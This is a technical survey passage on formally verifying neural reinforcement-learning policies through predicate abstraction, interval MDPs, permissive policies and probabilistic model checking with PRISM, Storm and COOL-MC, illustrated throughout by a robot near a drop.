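The first two conditions leave only x = 3, where z = 1, so the answer is UNSAT and the transition doesn't exist. Ordinary predicate abstraction ignores the policy, so it would leave out the condition on z and include the fall.

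Each query contains only one copy of the network, unlike in bounded model checking, but there are many queries, and whole-number variables make them slow to solve. Vinzent and colleagues therefore use Marabou to search for a real-valued solution first. If none exists, no whole-number solution exists either. If Marabou returns a fractional value such as x = 2.4, they search again, once with x ≤ 2 and once with x ≥ 3.

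The experiments covered policies with up to 128 hidden units for a racing game, stacking blocks, a sliding-tile puzzle and a transport task. Using few predicates made the cells large and each network query slow, while using many produced too many cells. The method worked best with an intermediate number, proving all the starting cells safe in the block tasks and 4,839 of 4,900 in the tile puzzle. Checking every state individually took less than a second for the racing game but ran out of memory on everything else. Outside the racing game, bounded model checking covered at most seven steps in 12 hours.

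In some cases, verifying the policy took less time than analysing the same environment without one. A fixed policy reaches fewer states, which can save more time than the network queries take.

### Finding the predicates automatically

In these experiments, the researchers chose the predicates by hand. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) treats this as the method's most important limitation. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) had already removed this limitation with a refinement loop in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*.

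The loop has to deal with a kind of spurious counterexample that ordinary systems don't have, in which the environment would allow a move but the policy doesn't choose it. Suppose the robot measures its position in centimetres, each step is 100 centimetres long, and one cell contains both 120 and 180. Going forward from either position would lead to the next cell, but the network goes forward only from 180. The transition exists because of 180, so a run that reaches the cell at 120 can't use it.

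The tool then adds the predicate x < 180, which separates the two positions. It can instead isolate 120 from all other positions, but this was less effective on the harder tasks. In both cases it also adds predicates that trace the distinction back to the start of the run.

Vinzent and colleagues prove that the loop always ends with a proof or a real violation, because the number of states is finite and every round separates at least two states that shared a cell. This is a stronger guarantee than Trainify offers, though it doesn't limit the time needed.

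Within 12 hours per case, the better version proved 14 of 27 policies safe, found violations in 6 and gave no answer for the other 7. The fastest proof took 9 seconds and the slowest almost 12 hours. The general-purpose model checker nuXmv found the same six violations, three of them faster, but proved no policy safe. All six violations were at most four steps long, so bounded model checking is still worth trying first. The tool usually reached its limit at around 80 predicates.

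The new predicates only roughly follow the boundary between the network's actions. *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023) looks for predicates better suited to the particular policy.

### Can cells certify someone else's policy?

Like BBReach, Trainify can't verify a policy that someone else has already trained, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge. A regulator or customer who receives a finished network therefore can't use the tool. This limitation matters less to a developer who controls the training, since Trainify barely reduced rewards on the six test tasks.

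The objection applies to Trainify's training method more than to cells in general. An engineer could always feed a finished network the centre of the current cell. This controller would choose one action per cell, so Trainify's model-checking step would work without retraining. As with a shield, the proof would cover the controller and not the original network. Performance could also suffer. In the cell [1, 3), for example, the robot would go back from 1.2 because that is the network's output for the centre, 2.

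Predicate abstraction avoids this compromise by including every action the network can choose in a cell. This works well when there are few actions, but a pendulum's policy outputs a force that can differ at every state. The engineer would have to bound the forces in each cell, which is the network analysis that Trainify was designed to avoid.

Neither approach accounts for how likely a transition is. Vinzent and colleagues removed the slippery road from the racing game because a crash is always possible if every action can fail. Merging states complicates adding probabilities to Trainify, although Jin and colleagues suggest that a slight extension would be enough. In the robot's cell [2, 4), the probability of falling in the next step is 0 below position 3 and 0.1 from there on, so the merged cell has only a range of probabilities. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement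 Learning* uses such ranges to represent the transitions of merged states, for networks that have already been trained.

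## Bounding the probability of failure when states or actions are merged

A range of failure probabilities for a cell of merged states can be enough to decide whether a policy meets a requirement. If the upper end of the range is within the limit, the policy meets the requirement from every state in the cell, and if the lower end is above the limit, the policy violates it. The same reasoning applies when a policy allows several actions and the robot might take any of them.

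### An imagined opponent

Suppose the engineer merges positions 2 and 3 of the robot near the drop. The merged model doesn't record which one the robot occupies, so the calculation assumes an opponent picks the position at every step.

The robot is most likely to fall if the opponent always picks 3. It then survives each step with probability 0.9, so it falls within four steps with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.3439. If the opponent always picks 2, the robot never falls. The probability of a fall within four steps is therefore between 0 and 0.3439, which is too wide a range to decide whether it meets the requirement of at most 0.05.

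The true probability is 0.0199 from position 2 and 0.109 from position 3. The upper bound is more than three times the larger of these because, when the robot goes back from 3 to 2, the opponent can put it at 3 again, which a real robot cannot do. Splitting the merged state prevents this and gives the exact values. The robot starts at 2, so it meets the requirement.

The merged model is itself an MDP, but the opponent makes the open choices instead of the policy. A model checker can calculate the highest failure probability over all these choices by working backwards from the last step.

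### MOSAIC and faulty actuators

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) applies this idea to real-valued states and neural networks. Its algorithm, MOSAIC, takes a deterministic policy and a deterministic model of the environment. The only randomness comes from faulty actuators, the parts that carry out an action. A fault model lists, for each action, the sequences of actions that may happen instead and their probabilities. For instance, an action may fail to happen, or a "sticky" action may happen twice. The robot's slipping wheels also fit this format, since "back" turns into "forward" with probability 0.1.

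MOSAIC starts with a box of possible start states and uses branch and bound to split it into smaller boxes, so that the network picks a single action throughout each one. For a given action, it adds a layer to the network whose output is negative exactly where the network picks that action. It then bounds this output and keeps splitting until the sign is clear. As in ProVe, the sign never becomes clear in boxes that contain the border between two actions, so the splitting stops at a set precision. For the result to be sound, the model has to allow both actions in the boxes that remain.

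For each smaller box and each possible fault, MOSAIC then uses interval arithmetic to calculate a box that contains every possible next state. It repeats this for a fixed number of steps. In the resulting MDP, the opponent chooses which of the smaller boxes the system is in.

Suppose the robot can start anywhere in [1.5, 2.5]. The network splits this region at 2. The probability of a fall within four steps is 0.01 from the left part and 0.0199 from the right part. The opponent picks the right part, so the bound for the whole region is 0.0199. This proves the requirement for infinitely many start positions. The bound is exact here because moving by whole steps never makes the boxes larger. With less simple dynamics, the boxes grow, as in any reachability analysis.

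MOSAIC gives only upper bounds. It counts a box as failed if any part of it has failed, so a box that straddles the edge of the track counts as a fall even though half of its positions are on the track. Choosing the most favourable boxes would therefore not give a valid lower bound. If the upper bound for a region of start states is too high, MOSAIC splits the region and recalculates that part of the model.

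Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on the pendulum and cart-pole, using networks with three hidden layers of 64 units. The analysis covered seven steps, and each action had a 0.2 probability of happening twice. The pendulum's model grew from about 160,000 states to 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement, and took about 50 minutes. Cart-pole needed up to 75,000 states and about 30 minutes. The upper bound on the probability of failure was 0 for a large part of the pendulum's start states, and refinement enlarged this part. For cart-pole, the bound was close to 0 over large regions.

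Seven steps is very short, only 0.14 seconds if cart-pole kept its usual step of 0.02 seconds. The experiments also don't show how far the bounds lie above the true probabilities, although checking this would have taken little computation. From one start state, seven actions that each happen once or twice allow only 2⁷ = 128 different runs, so enumerating them gives the exact failure probability for that state. The highest such probability among a sample of start states in a region would show how much of the region's bound reflects actual failure risk.

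### Policies that choose at random

Bacci (2022), in *Formal verification of deep reinforcement learning agents*, names three sources of uncertainty: noisy sensors, faulty actuators and the policy itself. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* deals with the third. MOSAIC can't handle a stochastic policy because it has to divide the states into a finite number of regions, within each of which the network behaves identically. A stochastic policy usually gives its actions slightly different probabilities in every state, so no such division exists.

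The 2022 method therefore gives each region a range of probabilities for every action. This produces an interval MDP, in which each transition has a lower and an upper limit on its probability instead of a single value. The opponent now makes two choices at each step, first the region and then probabilities that lie within the ranges and add up to 1. To find the worst case, the model checker starts every transition at its lower limit and gives the remaining probability to the most dangerous transitions first.

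The first task is to find the ranges. With scores b for back and f for forward, the softmax function makes the probability of going back equal to

eᵇ / (eᵇ + eᶠ).

Mixed-integer programs can't contain exponentials, so the method uses these programs only to find the lowest and highest score of each action in a region, which takes two programs per action. It then uses the highest b and the lowest f to compute the highest probability of going back.

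Suppose the robot uses the version of its network with two outputs, b(x) = ReLU(x − 1) and f(x) = ReLU(x − 3) + 1, and draws its action from the softmax of these scores. On [2.5, 4], b lies between 1.5 and 3 and f between 1 and 2. The method calculates that the robot goes back with a probability between 0.38 and 0.88, while the true range is 0.62 to 0.73. The calculated range is wider because the programs find the exact range of each score separately. The upper bound of 0.88 combines b = 3 with f = 1, but b reaches 3 only at x = 4, where f is 2.

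Using the programs to bound the differences between scores directly would avoid this loss, because the probabilities depend only on those differences. For the robot, b − f lies between 0.5 and 1, which gives the true range. With two or three actions, as in all the experiments, bounding the differences would take no more programs than bounding the scores separately.

The formula for combining the scores also seems to contain a misprint. It uses 1 minus the lowest score of a competing action where it should use the score itself. If an action scores 0 and its only competitor scores −5, the action's true probability is 0.993, but the printed formula gives an upper bound of 0.002.

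The proof that the method gives valid upper bounds also has an easily repaired gap. The proof lets the opponent take the upper limit of every range at once. On [2.5, 4] these limits are 0.88 for back and 0.62 for forward, which add up to 1.5 and so cannot be the probabilities of the two actions. To repair the proof, it is enough that the opponent can choose the probabilities that the policy actually uses in the current state. These lie within the ranges and add up to 1, so the worst-case probability of failure is at least as high as the true one, and the theorem holds.

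### Deciding where to split

Wide ranges make the bound useless, so the method splits a region until no action's range is wider than a chosen limit φ. The regions are template polyhedra, like the reachable sets in the authors' work on unlimited runs, and each split must follow one of the template's directions.

To choose a split, the method samples 1,000 states in the region and asks the network for the probability of each action. If the sampled probabilities already differ by more than φ, it can split at once without solving any programs. It takes the action whose probability varies most, sorts the sample along each direction and looks for the point that best separates states where the action is likely from states where it is unlikely. The measure is the cross-entropy

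H = −(1/m) Σᵢ [Yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − Yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)],

where m is the number of samples, pᵢ is the action's probability in state i, and Yᵢ is 1 on one side of the split and 0 on the other. A low value means a clean separation. If four states in a row have probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, splitting in the middle gives H = 0.16, and splitting after the first or third gives 0.51.

This works well when some probabilities are below one half and others are above it. If they range from 0.6 to 0.95, label 1 fits every state better, so the split with the lowest H falls at the edge of the region and leaves all the states on one side. Bacci and Parker set a minimum size for each piece, which at least guarantees some progress.

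### The bounds for three tasks

The experiments used cruise control, a pendulum and a bouncing ball that must not come to rest. The networks had two hidden layers, with 32 units per layer for the ball and 64 for the others. The number of steps was usually the largest the computer could check within three hours. To save time, the tool can reuse an earlier region when a new one lies entirely inside it. The table gives ten of the 20 results.

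| Task | Steps | Shape | φ | Reuse | States in model | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, small starting region | 20 | box | 0.1 | yes | 411 | 0 | 1 |
| Ball, large starting region | 20 | box | 0.1 | yes | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball, large starting region | 20 | box | 0.1 | no | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball, large starting region | 20 | octagon | 0.1 | yes | 6,273 | 0 | 33 |
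| Cruise control | 7 | box | 0.5 | yes | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagon | 0.5 | yes | 3,063 | 0.12 | 30 |
| Cruise control | 7 | custom | 0.33 | yes | 9,234 | 0.47 | 70 |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagon | 0.33 | yes | 6,394 | 0.078 | 60 |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagon | 0.33 | no | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | box | 0.5 | yes | 14,726 | 0.057 | 71 |

The five bounds for the same cruise control task range from 0.031 to 0.62. All are valid, so the lowest is the one to use, and the others are higher only because of the settings. An engineer who had tried only boxes with φ = 0.5 and reuse might have rejected a policy whose probability of failure is at most a twentieth of the bound those settings gave. Custom templates, which were essential for proving cruise control safe over unlimited runs, gave worse bounds here than octagons when the tool reused regions. On the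 pendulum, the analysis ran out of time with octagons and with smaller values of φ.

The ball results show less about the policy than they seem to. A softmax gives every action a probability above zero, so a bound of exactly 0 means that no sequence of actions can bring the ball to rest within 20 steps, unless the tool rounded tiny probabilities down to zero. An untrained policy would also pass this check. For the same starting region, boxes with reuse gave a bound of 0.63, which is entirely error.

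The cruise control bound depends heavily on how many steps the analysis covers. In the worst starting state, the rear car is 3 metres behind the front one and 4 metres per second faster, and it can brake at only 1 metre per second squared. Even under full braking, it hits the front car after about 0.84 seconds. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds, as in the 2021 version of the task, the seven steps end at 0.7 seconds, before the collision. With nine steps, the worst-case failure probability would be 1 for every policy. The bound of 0.031 is correct for seven steps, but it is not evidence that the car drives safely.

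### Where the time goes

Building the interval MDP took most of the time in these experiments. Work without neural networks confirms that solving it is the easier part. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023), which credits interval MDPs to a 2000 paper by Givan, Leach and Dean, estimates the ranges from samples of the noise disturbing the system, so more samples give narrower ranges. The guarantee holds with a confidence level that the user sets. The paper constructs controllers from models with hundreds of millions of transitions, so the limit of about 24,000 states in Bacci and Parker's work comes mainly from analysing the network. The mixed-integer encoding also restricts the choice of network, as Gross and colleagues point out.

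*Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) looks for tighter abstractions, and *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) distinguishes probability ranges that include zero from those that don't. In a run of unlimited length, the robot is certain to fall eventually if its slip probability lies between 0.05 and 0.15, but it might never fall if the range is 0 to 0.15. Under one of the paper's assumptions about the system, sampling enough runs ensures that each transition either has probability exactly zero or has a range that excludes zero.

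### Leaving actions open

The opponent can also choose actions. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) construct permissive policies, or "multi-strategies", which allow a set of actions in each state rather than just one. A permissive policy is sound for a requirement if every policy that keeps to the allowed actions meets the requirement. Soundness here is a property of the policy, not of a verifier. The aim is a controller that can adapt when an action becomes unavailable or someone adds a constraint.

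Suppose the robot may go either forward or back from position 1, while its other choices stay the same. Starting from position 2, its probability of falling within four steps is then between 0.0118 and 0.0199. The lower value comes from always going back at position 1, which usually takes the robot further from the edge. The upper value is below 0.05, so this permissive policy is sound. The same bounds hold for a stochastic policy that chooses between the two actions.

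If the robot may instead take either action at position 2, the highest probability of falling is 0.19. In the worst case it goes forward to 3, goes back to 2 and then does the same again, so it twice runs a 0.1 risk of falling. The permissive policy is therefore not sound, even though it allows the original, safe policy.

To compare permissive policies, Dräger and colleagues attach a penalty to each blocked action. Static penalties add up over all states. Dynamic penalties count how often the controller is expected to meet a blocked action, so blocking one in a rarely visited state adds little to the total. Suppose every blocked action has a penalty of 1 and the robot's allowed actions depend only on its position. Blocking "forward" at positions 2 and 3 gives a total static penalty of 2. No sound permissive policy has a lower total, because allowing both actions at either position raises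 the highest fall probability to 0.19.

A permissive policy can also choose its set of allowed actions at random, which sometimes lowers the penalty. For example, suppose there is a single choice between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with no reward, and the average reward must be at least 0.5. A fixed set must exclude the second action, for a penalty of 1. Blocking that action half the time also meets the requirement, with an average penalty of 0.5.

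### Finding the most permissive policy

Finding a sound permissive policy within a given penalty limit is NP-hard. Dräger and colleagues show this by encoding the knapsack problem, in which one picks items of high value without exceeding a weight limit. Penalties correspond to weights and rewards to values. With fixed sets of actions, the problem is also in NP, so a proposed solution is quick to check. For randomised sets, they place it in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly a great deal of time. A tighter bound would settle a long-standing open question about comparing sums of square roots.

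In practice, they use a mixed-integer program. A variable y(s, a) is 1 if the policy allows action a in state s and 0 if it doesn't. A real-valued variable x(s) stands for the lowest expected reward from s that any allowed behaviour can lead to. To express the probability of reaching a target, the engineer gives a reward of 1 on arrival. The central condition is

x(s) ≤ r(s, a) + Σₜ Tr(s, a, t) · x(t) + 1 − y(s, a),

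where r(s, a) is the immediate reward. If the policy allows a, the last two terms cancel, and x(s) can't exceed what a yields. If the policy blocks a, the extra 1 makes the condition harmless, because the method first scales all rewards to add up to less than 1. The solver minimises the total penalty while keeping x high enough in the initial state and leaving at least one action open in every state where the controller chooses. Further variables deal with loops. A state that returns to itself without reward would otherwise satisfy x(s) ≤ x(s) for any value, however high.

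The same program can include an environment that makes choices, such as a second robot that gets in the way. The guarantee then holds whatever the environment does. The solver improves its solution as it runs, so an engineer can stop it early and still have a sound permissive policy, though perhaps not the most permissive one.

The table gives the largest version of each of the six case studies, with the times taken to find an ordinary policy and to find an optimal permissive one using the solver Gurobi.

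| Case study | States | Requirement | Ordinary policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing services on cloud machines | 34,953 | success probability at least 0.999 | 0.1 s | 4.7 s |
| Choosing data sources for a phone app | 23,137 | limit on expected response time | 0.9 s | 47.6 s |
| Local energy grid | 62,245 | user breaks the protocol with probability at most 0.1 | 5.6 s | 19.4 s |
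| Investor in a hostile market | 21,593 | 90% of the best expected profit | 2.2 s | 209 s |
| Forming teams of agents | 96,666 | task completed with probability at least 0.9999 | 0.8 s | 3.8 s |
| Agreement in a sensor network | 1,240 | success probability at least 0.9999 | 0.05 s | 1.7 s |

In one solution, the investor has to buy shares immediately but can then act freely and still reach 90 per cent of the best profit. In another, the phone app always has at least two data sources to choose from, in case one fails.

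A model with more states doesn't always take longer to solve: the team model has more than four times as many states as the investor model but took about a fiftieth of the time. The choice of solver also matters. On the team model, CPLEX needed at least 184 seconds, and it sometimes reported a solution as optimal when it wasn't. Randomised permissive policies were harder to find. The program approximates their probabilities by fractions with a fixed denominator, and for most models the solver reached the five-minute limit before proving a solution optimal. In the sensor network, the penalty fell from 2 to 0.38 with a denominator of 100 but only to 1.9 with 200, presumably because the solver made less progress on the larger program within the time limit.

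### What permissive policies have to do with trained networks

This work synthesizes controllers rather than verifying a trained network, and none of its case studies involves learning. Gross and Spieker still cite it alongside verification methods.

Permissive policies could still help with verification. If a permissive policy is sound, its guarantee also holds for any trained network that picks only actions the policy allows. Verifying this requires only checking the network's choice in each state, without calculating probabilities. A network that fails the check may still be safe, since its forbidden action might do no harm in combination with its other choices.

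The citation is more likely there because the tool COOL-MC works in the opposite direction, deriving permissive policies from trained ones. Gross and colleagues call this feature abstraction. In their example, a taxi without an exact fuel sensor can't tell fuel levels 8, 9 and 10 apart. The tool allows every action that the trained policy would choose at any of these levels, and a model checker then calculates the best and worst case.

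If the robot couldn't tell positions 1 and 2 apart, feature abstraction would allow both actions at both positions, because the policy goes forward at 1 and back at 2. The probability of a fall within four steps would then lie between 0.0118 and 0.19, which is too wide a range to decide whether the policy meets the requirement. If the robot confused positions 2 and 3 instead, the probability would stay at exactly 0.0199, because the policy goes back at both and the model still records the robot's actual position. Merging positions 2 and 3 in the model itself gave a range from 0 to 0.3439.

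## Computing exact probabilities with a probabilistic model checker

Merging positions 2 and 3 in the example of the robot near the drop showed only that its probability of falling within four steps lies between 0 and 0.3439. Keeping every position separate gives a single probability, 0.0199. Probabilistic model checking uses unmerged models like this one, so all the states and transitions must fit in memory. Like Trainify, it uses only the network's output in each state, so the network's size and activation function don't matter.

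### Writing the requirement in PCTL

Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published PCTL in 1994. A PCTL formula sets a limit on the probability that runs from a state behave in a certain way, and a few operators describe that behaviour. The last column gives the probability for the robot at position 2.

| Operator | Meaning | Example | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X b ("next") | b holds in the next state | X (position 3) | 0.1 |
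| a U b ("until") | b holds at some point, and a holds at every step before that | (position 2 or beyond) U fallen | 0.011 |
| F b ("eventually") | b holds at some point | F fallen | 1 |
| F≤k b | b holds within k steps | F≤4 fallen | 0.0199 |

The robot's requirement is P≤0.05(F≤4 fallen), and the robot meets it.

Formulas can contain other formulas. P≥0.9(X P≤0(X fallen)) means that, with probability at least 0.9, the robot's next position is one from which it can't fall in a single step. A model checker first finds the positions that satisfy the inner formula, 0, 1 and 2, and then calculates the probability that the next position is one of them. From position 2 this probability is 0.9, so the formula holds there.

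A PCTL formula is either true or false in a state, but model checkers can also return the probability itself, as Gross notes in his paper on quantum policies. The probability is more useful because an engineer can see from it whether a policy passes easily or only just.

### Working backwards from the last step

If the property has a step limit, the model checker calculates the answer for zero steps, then for one, then for two, and so on. Let pₖ(s) be the probability of a fall within k steps from position s. It is 1 if the robot has already fallen. Otherwise p₀(s) = 0 and

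pₖ(s) = Σₛ′ P(s, s′) · pₖ₋₁(s′).

| Steps allowed | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.109 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.0199 | 0.109 |

The robot at position 2 moves to 1 with probability 0.9 and to 3 with probability 0.1, so the last entry for position 2 is 0.9 · 0.01 + 0.1 · 0.109 = 0.0199. Each round uses every transition once, so the work is proportional to the number of steps times the number of transitions.

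Without a step limit there is no last step to start from, and the probabilities become the unknowns in a system of linear equations. Take the "until" example from the table, in which the robot falls before it ever stands at position 1. If x₂ and x₃ are the probabilities from positions 2 and 3, then

x₂ = 0.1 · x₃ and x₃ = 0.9 · x₂ + 0.1.

The solution is x₂ = 1/91, or about 0.011. Before solving the equations, the model checker has to search the graph for states that cannot reach the target and set their probabilities to 0. Otherwise loops would leave the equations without a unique solution, as in the search for permissive policies.

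Similar equations give the average time until an event. For the robot they are

t₁ = 1 + t₂, t₂ = 1 + 0.9 · t₁ + 0.1 · t₃ and t₃ = 1 + 0.9 · t₂,

so t₂ = 200. The robot is certain to fall eventually, but on average this takes 200 steps. If someone reported only the probability of 1, an engineer might think that the policy was much worse than it is.

### PRISM, Storm and models without a policy

Two widely used tools are PRISM, which David Parker helped to develop, and Storm, a newer program that also reads PRISM's modelling language. *A STORM is Coming* (2017) announced its release. In PRISM's language, an engineer describes the environment with rules instead of listing its transitions. A single rule covers going back from positions 1, 2 and 3:

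[back] 1 ≤ x ≤ 3 → 0.9 : (x′ = x − 1) + 0.1 : (x′ = x + 1).

The tool expands such rules into the full list of states, which can become very long. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a children's board game in which the players roll a die to pick sixteen pieces of fruit before a raven arrives. Even this game has about 22,500 states. A check can therefore run out of time or memory, which *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) counts as one of the three possible outcomes.

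Both tools can analyse an MDP without a policy. In each round, they take the action that gives the highest or lowest probability instead of a fixed one. The robot's highest probability of a fall within four steps is 1, because it could go forward twice. The lowest is 0.0118. These are the values for the worst and best possible policies, so they do not show whether the trained policy meets its limit of 0.05.

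### How COOL-MC builds the chain

COOL-MC connects Storm to a trained network. It runs the network on the initial state to get an action, then uses the PRISM rules to find every state that action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until no new states appear. Storm then checks the formula on the resulting Markov chain.

For the robot, COOL-MC would start at position 2, where the policy's action is "back", and add positions 1 and 3. From 1 the robot returns to 2, and from 3 it reaches 2 or 4. It never reaches position 0, so the chain has four states and six transitions. The full MDP has five states and eleven transitions, assuming the robot can't go back from 0.

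Gross and colleagues ran COOL-MC on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The table shows some of their results. In the collision task, an agent has to avoid two moving obstacles on a square grid.

| Task | States in MDP | Transitions in MDP | States in chain | Transitions in chain | Time to build | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 39,608 | 252 | 507 | 5 s | under 1 s |
| Stock market | 14,760 | 89,506 | 130 | 377 | under 1 s | under 1 s |
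| James Bond (Atari) | 172,032 | 3,182,592 | 159,744 | 1,105,920 | 1,997 s | under 1 s |
| Collision, 10×10 | 1,077,628 | 118,595,768 | 1,000,000 | 29,256,683 | 3,106 s | 226 s |
| Collision, 11×11 | 1,885,813 | 211,956,692 | 1,771,561 | 52,433,826 | 3,909 s | 314 s |
| Collision, 12×12 | 3,148,444 | 359,797,152 | 2,985,984 | 89,198,366 | 6,619 s | failed |

Storm alone ran out of memory on the full 10×10 collision model, but fixing the policy made the model small enough to check. The reduction came almost entirely from removing transitions, since the resulting chain still has 93 per cent of the MDP's states. The taxi policy, by comparison, visits 3 per cent of the states in its MDP. The collision chain has exactly 10⁶ states, and the chains for the larger grids have 11⁶ and 12⁶. An agent and two obstacles on an n×n grid have n⁶ possible arrangements, so the policy apparently reaches all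 of them.

A bigger computer would not help much. With a hundred times the memory, the method could handle a grid of about 24×24 instead of 11×11. Adding a third obstacle to the 11×11 grid would multiply the number of states by 121.

The collision result of 470.73 for the 10×10 grid is presumably the average number of steps before the agent collides. It is too large to be a probability, and Gross and colleagues write the query with the letter T, which normally stands for expected time in Storm. The result rises to 546.18 on the 11×11 grid, where one would expect a collision to take longer. The corresponding number for the robot is 200.

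Because the calculation produces a value for every state, it can also show where a policy is weak. In one task, an agent crosses a frozen lake on which it moves in the chosen direction only a third of the time. Under the trained network's control, the agent fell into the water with probability 0.18, and the values for the individual states showed that all the risk came from a single square.

### Policies that choose at random

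COOL-MC originally treated a stochastic policy as if it always took its most likely action, which can give the wrong verdict. Suppose the robot follows the earlier stochastic policy at position 2, going back with probability 0.8 and forward with probability 0.2, and acts as usual elsewhere. Its probability of falling within four steps is 0.055, which is above the limit. If it is treated as always going back from position 2, the computed probability is only 0.0199, so the robot wrongly passes.

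Gross and Spieker correct this by following every action whose probability is above zero. Their method builds a smaller MDP from these actions, then turns it into the induced Markov chain. They compared the results with those from the shortcut and from checking the full MDP ("naive monolithic model checking"), which gives the highest probabilities any policy can reach. In Freeway a chicken crosses a busy road, in Crazy Climber a climber dodges falling objects, and Avoidance is a small version of the collision task.

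| Task and query | Most likely action only | Stochastic policy | Full MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reaches the other side | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) | 1.0 (496 states, 0.06 s) |
| Crazy Climber: collides | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 0.4 s) |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) | 1.0 (15,625 states, 2.0 s) |

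Crazy Climber is the clearest case against the shortcut, which changes the computed probability of a collision from 1.0 to 0. The result of 1.0 doesn't show that the policy is bad, because the query has no step limit. In a finite chain, if a collision is reachable from every state, one will eventually happen with probability 1, however small the individual transition probabilities are. A softmax gives every action a nonzero probability, so an excellent climber and an untrained one would probably both score 1.0. A query such as "collides within 100 steps" would have distinguished them.

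In all three tasks in the table, the stochastic policies reached exactly as many states as the full MDP contains, so following every action saved no states. Only the number of transitions fell, by 28 to 42 per cent, although Gross and Spieker write that the full MDP has more states and transitions than either alternative. Transitions probably fell because several actions can lead to the same state, and the chain needs only one transition for all of them. At position 2, for example, the robot's MDP has two transitions to position 3, one for each action, and the chain has one.

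This saving may not reduce peak memory use, because the method, as Gross and Spieker describe it, builds the MDP of possible actions before converting it to a chain, and for a softmax policy that MDP is as large as the original. A program could avoid this by calculating each state's chain transitions directly. An engineer could also drop very unlikely actions and count them as failures. If the dropped actions in each state have a total probability of at most one in a million, this adds at most 0.0001 to the computed failure probability over 100 steps.

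In Avoidance, the shortcut reached only 625 states, which is the number of ways to place two obstacles on a 5×5 grid. The agent may therefore never leave its cell when it always takes its most likely action. The collision probability is 0.84 with and without the shortcut, even though the agent seems to behave quite differently in the two cases.

The full MDP took two seconds or less in every task because no network was involved. Running the network on one state after another took up nearly all the time in the other two methods. This time should be easier to reduce than the number of states, since a network can process many states at once.

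### How exact the answer is

Gross repeatedly describes the results of this method as exact. For properties with a step limit, this is fair because the calculation ends after a fixed number of iterations and only rounding errors remain.

Properties without a step limit are harder to check. Solving millions of equations directly takes too long, so model checkers usually use value iteration, which repeats the backward calculation until the values barely change. This stopping rule can give very inaccurate results, because the values may change slowly while they are still far from correct.

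Suppose the robot's wheels slip with probability 0.0005 and the tolerance is one in a million. The first round raises the value at position 3 to 0.0005. The second raises the value at position 2 to 0.00000025 and changes nothing else. This is below the tolerance, so the calculation stops and returns 0.00000025 for an event that is certain to happen. (Real tools usually catch this particular case, because a search of the graph shows in advance that a fall is certain.)

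*Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) reports such an error. Given a small MDP in which the correct probability was 0.75, and a tolerance of one in a million, PRISM and Storm both returned 0.7248. A tolerance a hundred times smaller gave 0.7497, still without guaranteeing accuracy. Both tools used value iteration by default at the time. According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), nobody had known a reliable stopping rule until a few years earlier.

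Interval iteration runs the calculation twice, once starting from 0 and once from 1, so that the true value always lies between the two results. It stops when they are close enough. This can be slow. It took about 300,000 rounds on the small MDP and would take about a hundred million for the robot with rare slips.

Quatmann and Katoen's method often needs fewer rounds. After k steps, some runs have reached the target, some can no longer reach it, and the rest are undecided. For each state, the method calculates what share of the decided runs reached the target. The share of undecided runs that eventually reach the target must lie between the smallest and largest of these shares, which gives a lower and an upper bound. Every decided run of the robot ends in a fall, so the smallest and largest shares are both 1, and the method returns the correct answer after three steps. On a large set of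 benchmarks, it was about 20 per cent faster on average than interval iteration.

Even with a sound stopping rule, rounding can make a result wrong. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) addresses this problem. An engineer who needs a guaranteed number therefore has to choose the solver's settings carefully, especially when the result is close to the limit.

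The computed probability is also exact only for the model, and differences between the model and the system it represents usually cause more error than the arithmetic. The Freeway model simplifies the game, with fewer pixels and the chicken always in the middle column. COOL-MC lets an engineer train a policy in one environment and verify it in a separate PRISM model, but it doesn't check that the two agree.

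### Games with several players

*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) extends the method to games in which several trained policies take turns. The state includes a variable for whose turn it is, and COOL-MC runs that player's network. Together the networks act like one large policy, so the rest of the method stays the same. The method again treats stochastic policies as always taking their most likely action.

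The best evidence for the method comes from a simplified Pokémon battle. Near the end of the game, with 20 health points and one healing potion left, the full MDP had 31.5 million states and ran out of memory. The chain had 6,720 states, a reduction by a factor of more than 4,000, and Storm calculated in under seven minutes that the first player uses its potion with probability 0.65. For a whole battle, with 100 health points, the full MDP again ran out of memory, and the chain was unfinished after 24 hours.

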